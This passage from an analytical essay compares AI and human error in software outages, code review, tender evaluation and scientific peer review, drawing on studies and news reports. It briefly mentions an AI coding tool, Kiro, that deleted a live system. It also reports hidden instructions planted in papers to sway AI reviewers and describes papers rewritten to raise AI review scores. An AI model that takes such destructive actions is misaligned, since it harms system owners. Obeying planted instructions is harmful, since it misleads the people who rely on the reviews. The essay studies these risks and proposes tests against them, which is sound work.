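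A second person's approval might well have prevented the deletion with little extra work, and this remains the strongest criticism of Amazon. The Decoder argues that adding this safeguard afterwards doesn't fit well with blaming the user. I'm not convinced, because peer review is a sensible response to human error too. But the late addition does suggest that AWS gave Kiro access to live systems before it had good enough checks against mistakes by either people or the tool.

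### Advice from an outdated wiki

A similar dispute followed in March, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for.

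Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let an engineer's mistake spread too far.

Without the AI tool, an engineer could have searched the wiki, found the same bad advice, perhaps more slowly, and made the same mistake. But someone who opened the page might have noticed its date or a colleague's warning, which an AI summary can leave out. Counting only AI-written code would miss failures like this, in which the AI influences a person who then makes the change.

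The deleted reference doesn't settle the matter either. Staff may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. Even if it was right, AI's involvement in several incidents wouldn't show that incidents had become more common. If engineers used AI for most of their changes, it would have been involved in most incidents even if it made each change safer.

### Twice as many code changes

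*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on rates. It studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

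| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target, and the quality measures barely changed. One of them, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts), fell slightly. This differs slightly from the share of changes that developers later undid, because the researchers counted reverts when they were made and didn't trace each one back to the original change.

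As with benefit fraud findings, a constant error rate produces more errors as volume grows. Suppose 2 percent of pull requests contain a serious fault both before and after the switch to AI. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so for every 1,000 pull requests before, 20 of them faulty, there would now be 3,100, with 62 faulty.

AI would not be responsible for all 42 additional faults, because the company also had more active developers. At the old pace, the larger staff would have produced about 1,480 pull requests, with 30 faults. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output per developer by 1.5 to 2.09. They give a range because part of the increase reached everyone at once and may have had other causes. On those figures, AI accounts for between 21 and 32 of the 62 faults. To keep faults to the 30 expected at the old pace, the company would have needed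 to cut the share of pull requests with faults from 2 percent to about 1 percent.

The number of reverts grew more slowly than output. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests. The company also gained much more new software, with about 2.1 times as many feature changes per developer. Whether more faults are acceptable in exchange depends on the kind of fault. A broken button in a new feature mostly affects the people who use that feature. A single security flaw in it can expose every customer's data to an attacker, including the data of customers who never wanted the feature.

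### Why reverts can miss security flaws

Developers usually revert a change because something visibly stops working. A missing permission check may go unnoticed because the page still loads and legitimate users see what they expect. The flaw can stay in the product for years until an attacker or a security researcher finds it. By then, other code may depend on the faulty change, so developers will probably write a repair instead of reverting it. Neither the hidden flaw nor the later repair would count as a revert.

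Weaker review could also keep reverts low, because people who look at less code notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They reasonably interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the results provide little information about security.

They also found that AI-authored pull requests were almost 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. This concerns who wrote the revert, not who wrote the code it removed, so it isn't evidence that AI code is safer. Undoing a change often takes a single click, so developers have little reason to use AI for it.

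The researchers also found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files, and a week is far too short for most hidden security flaws to be found.

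### Comparing vulnerabilities in AI and human code

A researcher could measure the security of AI-written code by giving a model 100 programming tasks and scanning the results for known types of vulnerability. If 40 of the programs had one, that would be a good reason not to use the code unchecked, but the test would only compare the code with a fixed standard. To find out whether AI made programming less secure, the researcher would also need human code for the same tasks, written with similar time and instructions and checked by the same scanner.

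Code from real projects is more realistic, but developers choose which tasks to give to AI. In this invented example, AI is worse than people at both kinds of task.

| | AI changes | Flawed | Human changes | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 900 | 18 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Security-sensitive tasks | 100 | 20 (20%) | 700 | 105 (15%) |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 1,000 | 108 (10.8%) |

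AI appears almost three times as safe overall because people kept most of the difficult work. The comparison can also make AI look less safe than it is, for example if hurried beginners use AI for login pages while experienced engineers write theirs by hand.

How closely reviewers check the code can also distort the results. Suppose AI and human code each start with ten flaws per 100 changes, but reviewers who distrust AI find six of the ten in its code and only four in their colleagues' code. A study of flaws found during review would make AI look worse. A study of flaws left in the finished product would make it look better, because four would remain in the AI code and six in the human code.

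At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others of similar size. Reviewers elsewhere may be less careful. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. The company behind the survey sells code-scanning software, so it benefits if people think developers check too little.

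The most convincing design would randomly assign the same tasks to developers with and without AI, then have security specialists examine the code without knowing who had used it. Some research on maintenance comes close. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later had to extend code written with AI help were at no measurable disadvantage. They also cite their own earlier study of open-source projects, which found that the AI tool Cursor increased the complexity of the code over time. But these studies concern maintainability, and code that is easy to extend can still be vulnerable to attack.

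Human-written code suitable for comparison is also becoming scarce. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The rest probably includes unusual tasks and work by developers reluctant to use AI, so it would poorly represent how the company wrote code in 2024. Old code avoids this problem, but people have had more time to find its flaws.

### Harms caused and harms avoided

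Organisations investigate outages that AI causes, but have nothing to investigate when AI prevents one. Lehner and Yeo argue that this difference can lead an organisation to reject a tool that does more good than harm. They use the term "counterfactual miss" for a bad decision that would not have happened without AI, and "counterfactual hit" for a good decision that happened only because of AI.

Their main example is a clinic where AI helps doctors look for cancer. In their illustrative numbers, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, and doctors find 145 of those cases without AI and 160 with it. The AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Lehner and Yeo assume that later reviews trace 80 percent of those misses to the AI, but only 1 percent of the additional finds. On average, the clinic would therefore learn of eight patients the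 AI had harmed and 0.25 patients it had helped.

They then give each outcome a value for the clinic. If the values reflect only whether the diagnoses are right, they average 0.40 per patient with AI and 0.18 without. The clinic loses another 30 points for a miss that reviewers trace to the AI, because of possible lawsuits and accusations that the doctor deferred to a machine, but gains only 5 more for a find that they trace to it. With these and some smaller adjustments for false alarms, the value of using AI falls to 0.15, so the clinic is better off rejecting the AI even though its patients would benefit from it.

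Correcting either of two imbalances would reverse the decision. If reviewers noticed 80 percent of the additional finds as well, the value of using AI would be about 0.25. If they still noticed only 1 percent, but the penalty for a miss were 5 points instead of 30, the value would be about 0.35. So even an organisation that can't change how courts or newspapers react could make better decisions by recording what the AI gets right.

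Lehner and Yeo suggest something similar for parole. If a new algorithm replaces an old one, the public hears about serious crimes committed by people the new algorithm released, but not about crimes it prevented. Running both algorithms side by side would also reveal crimes by people only the old one would have released. A software company could do the same by logging each serious flaw that an AI reviewer finds in code a person has approved, and each one that a person finds in code the AI has approved.

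Unlike the clinic, Amazon sells its AI tool, Kiro, to other companies, so it has good reason to blame the user for a mistake. A clinic may exaggerate the AI's part in a mistake to justify avoiding the tool, so neither is a neutral judge of what would have happened without the AI.

### When the extra weight is reasonable

Giving more weight to harm caused by AI only because somebody can trace it is a bias. A patient whose cancer goes undetected is harmed just as much whether or not a machine contributed to the mistake. A clinic that accepts 15 more missed cancers per 1,000 patients to avoid embarrassment is putting its reputation ahead of their health.

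A company's responsibility for its tool can justify giving some extra weight to the harm the tool causes. A company that introduces a tool exposes people to a new risk, often without asking them, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. It also has more control over its own tool than over accidents in general, and holding it accountable for avoidable failures gives it a reason to add safeguards such as peer review. These are reasons to compensate victims and fix the tool, but rarely to give up a large overall benefit.

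A single failure can also be good evidence that the tool is more dangerous than its developers believed. Lehner and Yeo argue that the case of the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco did not contradict the company's favourable safety statistics, but those statistics came from Cruise itself, and the comparison with human Uber drivers was unfavourable to Cruise. An unusual failure should count for more when the evidence of a benefit is this uncertain than when it rests on hundreds of millions of well-documented miles.

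The best reason for caution is that copies of the same software can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in a given month. If their engineers make unrelated mistakes, about ten companies will have an outage, and there will rarely be more than 20. If all 1,000 rely on one AI tool with a shared flaw, there might be a 99 percent chance of no outages and a 1 percent chance that every company fails at once. The expected number is still ten, but during the shared failure customers could not switch to a competitor, and the specialists who repair such systems would be overwhelmed.

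Holger Mueller, another analyst quoted by Tech Brew, says the bar for AI code should be "the human error rate", but warns that vulnerabilities could spread more widely if the big cloud companies all use the same AI coding platform. A tool could meet that bar in every company that tested it and still make simultaneous failures across companies more likely. To detect this risk, a regulator would need to know how many companies use the same tool and whether it tends to make the same mistakes in each, which no single company's error rate can show.

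## Tender evaluation and peer review: comparing processes when nobody knows the right answer

When officials choose between bids for a government contract, it can be unclear whether they made a mistake, unlike when an AI coding tool takes a service offline. They never see how the losing suppliers would have done the work, and two experienced evaluators can score the same bid differently without either being clearly wrong. Scientific peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication, has the same difficulty. To compare people with AI in either field, researchers need a substitute for the right answer, and the result depends heavily on which one they pick.

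### A safety case for an AI evaluator

Lee and colleagues describe a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally, two people score each bid independently on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk, then settle their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. The pilot replaces one of the two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The model gets the bid and the scoring rules but no past decisions, because learning from old scores could have made it agree with people more often without judging bids any better.

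Lee and colleagues build a safety case to decide whether the pilot is acceptable. A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for its use, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

The claim here can't be that the AI scores bids correctly, because no list of correct scores exists. Instead, it is that an AI and a person together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal-risk argument:

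marginal risk = risk with an AI and a person − risk with two people

A result of zero or less favours the new pair. A small positive result can also be acceptable if it stays within a margin set in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial.

Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and criticised those that relied on a baseline without establishing how well anyone had checked it. Their own safety case uses two human evaluators as the baseline because procurement policy already accepts them. That acceptance is a good reason to choose this baseline, but it isn't evidence that two people usually pick the best bid.

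### The test with 200 invented tenders

Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic tender cases from historical scoring rubrics. A pair of people and a pair made up of the AI and one person assessed every case under the same rules. Inconsistency averaged 3.0 percent between the two people and 2.8 percent between the AI and the person, so the marginal risk was −0.2 percentage points. The limit was 5 percent. The researchers also measured fairness and the quality of the evaluators' justifications but give no figures for either. They conclude that government bodies can safely adopt the AI as a partial replacement for human evaluators.

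A difference of 0.2 points is too small to favour either pair. If inconsistency means the share of tenders on which a pair disagreed, the difference is less than half a tender (6 against 5.6). A count of tenders must be a whole number, so the figure is probably an average over several scores per tender, but the paper doesn't define it. The definition affects how certain the result is. With 200 yes-or-no results, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI pair would run from about 1 to 6 percent, which goes past the limit.

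It is unclear what the limit applies to. Lee and colleagues compare it with the AI pair's inconsistency of 2.8 percent, but elsewhere they give 2.8 percent as the difference between the pairs. If the limit applies to the AI pair's inconsistency, the AI pair could be two-thirds more inconsistent than the human pair and still pass. If it applies to the difference, inconsistency could rise from 3 to 8 percent. Both limits are lenient for a claim that the new process is no worse.

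### More agreement, more mistakes

A bigger problem is that two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. In this invented example, pairs of evaluators pass or fail 1,000 bids, and we know the right decision for each bid. The person in the second pair sees the AI's assessment before deciding.

| Result for 1,000 bids | Two people | AI and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 965 | 946 |
| One right, one wrong | 30 | 28 |
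| Both wrong | 5 | 26 |
| Mistakes by each evaluator | 20 | 40 |

Disagreement falls from 3.0 to 2.8 percent, as in the real test, but each evaluator makes twice as many mistakes. A third person reviews only the bids on which the evaluators disagree, so nobody rechecks a bid that both got wrong. Even if the third person is always right, the number of wrong decisions rises more than fivefold, from 5 to 26.

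In the real test, the evaluators worked independently, so the AI's assessments could not influence the other evaluator's. In use, the system gives its assessments and justifications to the remaining evaluator, who may rely on them. The test therefore left out one of the most likely causes of shared mistakes.

When each bid simply passes or fails, disagreement between two people sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. If they disagree on 30 bids, one of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. Disagreement doesn't set a useful maximum, because they could both be wrong about any number of the other bids.

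An evaluator can fail a test of agreement because it is fairer than its partner. Suppose both people favour a familiar supplier and wrongly pass 60 of its bids. They agree about all 60, so their bias doesn't make them disagree more often. If an AI replaced one of them and judged those bids correctly, it would disagree with the remaining person on 60 of the 1,000 bids, or 6 percent, which exceeds the 5 percent limit.

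### Bids written to please an AI

With synthetic tenders, no real supplier can lose a contract because of the experiment. But the people who write the tenders may leave out forged references, collusion between bidders, and tricks they haven't thought of. Suppliers may also write their bids differently once they know an AI will read them.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, note that some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. They tried a simpler method, giving a language model a paper and its AI review and asking it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the research was the same. A supplier could have a bid rewritten in the same way, without hiding anything. People also give higher marks to good writing, so a fair test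 would show original and rewritten bids to both human and AI evaluators and compare how much their scores rise.

Lee and colleagues' tender test left out parts of their general method. That method also calls for checking whether the AI's answers change when someone rewords the question, and for having people or other AI systems try to make the AI fail. They acknowledge that results depend on how representative the test cases are, that outsiders may struggle to reproduce the results, and that the company behind a model can change it without the user having any say.

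The tender test supports a narrower claim than the one made for it. On cases like these, this version of the AI disagreed with a person about as often as another person did. That helps an office predict how many disputes it will have to settle, but not whether it will choose suppliers as well as before.

### AI reviewers against paid experts

Researchers can ask judges which of two assessments is better instead of measuring agreement. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) did this with 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no other tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

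This human baseline was strong, unlike many of those that Wei and colleagues criticised. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their human review as high or very high. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) cites the journal editor Paul Bloom, who thinks AI should be compared with the tired, overburdened and unpaid median reviewer. For most journals, that reviewer is the alternative to AI, and an AI that beats well-paid experts would probably beat the median reviewer by more.

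The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which compared each pair of reviews in both orders. A review won only if the judge ranked it higher both times. The results come from Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

| Judge or check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
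| GPT-5.5 | The two reviews | AI review won 132 of 134 pairs, with no consistent winner in the other two |
| GPT-5.5, later check | The two reviews and the manuscript | AI review preferred in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Three former journal editors, 10 pairs each | The two reviews | AI review chosen 26 times out of 30 |
| Audit of claims | Each review's claims and the manuscript | 5.5% of AI claim assessments wrong (57 of 1,039), against 15.9% of human ones (152 of 956) |

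### Do AI judges share AI reviewers' tastes?

King and Worthington chose an AI judge from a different company than the AI reviewer, but the two models may still evaluate papers in similar ways. Li (2026) makes this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?* and cites Baumann and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores (1 would be a perfect match). An AI judge may therefore prefer a review because it raises the points the judge would have raised. As with the tenders, agreement between similar evaluators is weak evidence that either is right.

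Shared taste probably doesn't fully explain the AI reviews' advantage. According to Turner, the advantage remained when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. The human editors also chose the AI review in 87 percent of their 30 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 70 to 95 percent, so the editors probably had a clear preference, even though the sample is small.

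Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. According to EconoTimes, they had not read the manuscripts at all. Such an editor can tell whether a review is clear, specific and thorough, but often can't tell whether its main criticism is correct. The audit of claims partly makes up for this, and the AI did much better on it. But the audit counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. A reviewer could make ten correct minor points, miss the flaw that ruins the paper, and still get a perfect result.

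Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that an AI model generated the qualities the judge used to compare the reviews, and that few of the papers were qualitative. The editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. But Erz credits King and Worthington with checking for many other possible problems.

Studies with different judges have produced more mixed results. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each criticism in a review separately. Reviews by GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. The AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Li also cites a study in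 which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors know their papers better than any other judge, but they may prefer reviews that give them less work.

The people who decide whether a conference accepts a paper have usually read its reviews, so their decision isn't an independent right answer against which to judge those reviews. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that had both human and AI-generated reviews. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the human scores rank the accepted paper higher about 82 percent of the time, and the AI scores 71 percent. That could mean that human reviewers were better judges, or that the conference gave their reviews more weight. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that three AI models also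 rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but cautions against treating AI ratings as interchangeable with human judgements.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, or whether AI reviews would help editors decide what to publish. They also want evidence from outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. Their study is good evidence that AI can write feedback that readers prefer and that contains fewer false statements. Researchers could test whether the feedback is more useful by randomly giving authors an AI or a human review, then having specialists compare the revised papers without knowing which review each author received.

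### Tests to run before switching

An organisation can get better evidence than either study provides while its old process is still running.

| Test | What it reveals | What it can miss | What remains once the old process has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both processes on the same cases | Where they differ and, with expert review, which is more accurate | Mistakes that both make | Archived cases and decisions |
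| Plant cases with known answers | How many known faults each process misses | Faults nobody thought to plant | A test of the new process alone |
| Send the same test attacks to staff and system | How easily someone can deceive each | Attacks nobody tried | A test of the new process alone |
| Keep a random share on the old process | How results differ in real use, including changes over time | Rare failures, if the share is small | Nothing, unless the organisation rebuilds the old process |

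A tender office could run both processes on the same bids, with two people still making the decisions while the AI scored the bids separately. Nobody involved in the award would see the AI's scores. A panel of specialists would then examine every bid on which the AI and one of the evaluators disagreed, without knowing which decision was the AI's. As in the bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, mistakes that both made don't affect the difference between them, so the disagreements are enough to show which made fewer. If the evaluator was wrong in 18 of 28 disagreements and the AI in the other 10, the AI made eight fewer mistakes, however many they made together.

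The panel still wouldn't know how often either was wrong, but it could look for shared mistakes by checking a random sample of the bids on which the evaluators agreed. In the earlier example with 1,000 bids, checking 300 of these would reveal about eight mistakes for the AI pair and one or two for the human pair. The office should repeat this check in a trial where the person can see the AI's assessment, as they would in the new process.

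Planting test bids gives the office cases where it knows the right answer, which it doesn't for real tenders. It could copy old bids and insert faults, such as a price that doesn't add up, an expired insurance certificate or a forged reference. It should include sound bids too, because otherwise an evaluator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If staff catch 80 percent of the faults and the AI catches 90 percent, the office needs about 200 faulty bids for each process to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

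Li mentions a study that compared how many deliberate errors in clinical trials people and AI could find. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that such a test has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. An error-finding test would have the same limitation for tenders, because an evaluator who finds every wrong total may still be poor at judging whether a supplier can build a bridge.

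Any organisation, including Meta, can compare its staff with its new system by sending both the same fake requests, but the average success rate can mislead. Suppose testers try ten tricks on a help desk, many times each. Staff fall for every trick about 20 percent of the time, while the software resists nine of them and always falls for the tenth. The software's average is only 10 percent, but an attacker who discovers the tenth trick will use only that one and succeed every time. The organisation should therefore look at the success rate of the most effective trick as well as the average.

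Testing both processes with identical attacks also misses weaknesses that only one of them has. Bribery works on people, for example, and hidden text in a document may work only on software. After the matched test, two teams with the same time and budget, one per process, could try to defeat their assigned process in any way the organisation allows.

Tests before launch can't show how real suppliers or attackers will respond to the new process. To learn that, the organisation has to keep a random share of cases on the old process, much as a payment company can release some flagged payments at random. A tender office should assign whole contracts at random, because competing bids need the same evaluators. It could then compare cost overruns, complaints and successful legal challenges under the two processes. These outcomes don't show whether a losing bid was better, but they would help show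 whether the AI was leading the office to choose worse suppliers.

The staff who handle this share must also work without AI, which is becoming hard to ensure. Baumann and colleagues report that 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated, according to detection software. The ICML 2026 conference flagged about 1 percent of its reviews because reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. A journal that compares AI with its current reviewers may therefore have a baseline that already includes AI-generated reviews. This was less of a problem for King and Worthington because many of their human reviews were written before ChatGPT existed.

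Once the old process has gone, an organisation can still ask people to reassess archived cases, but these people may have less practice than the original staff, or may be used to working with AI. Archived bids also come from suppliers who were writing for human evaluators. Before switching, the organisation should at least save a random sample of complete cases, with each evaluator's original score, the time they took and the information they had. The final agreed score doesn't show how often the evaluators disagreed or which of them changed their minds.
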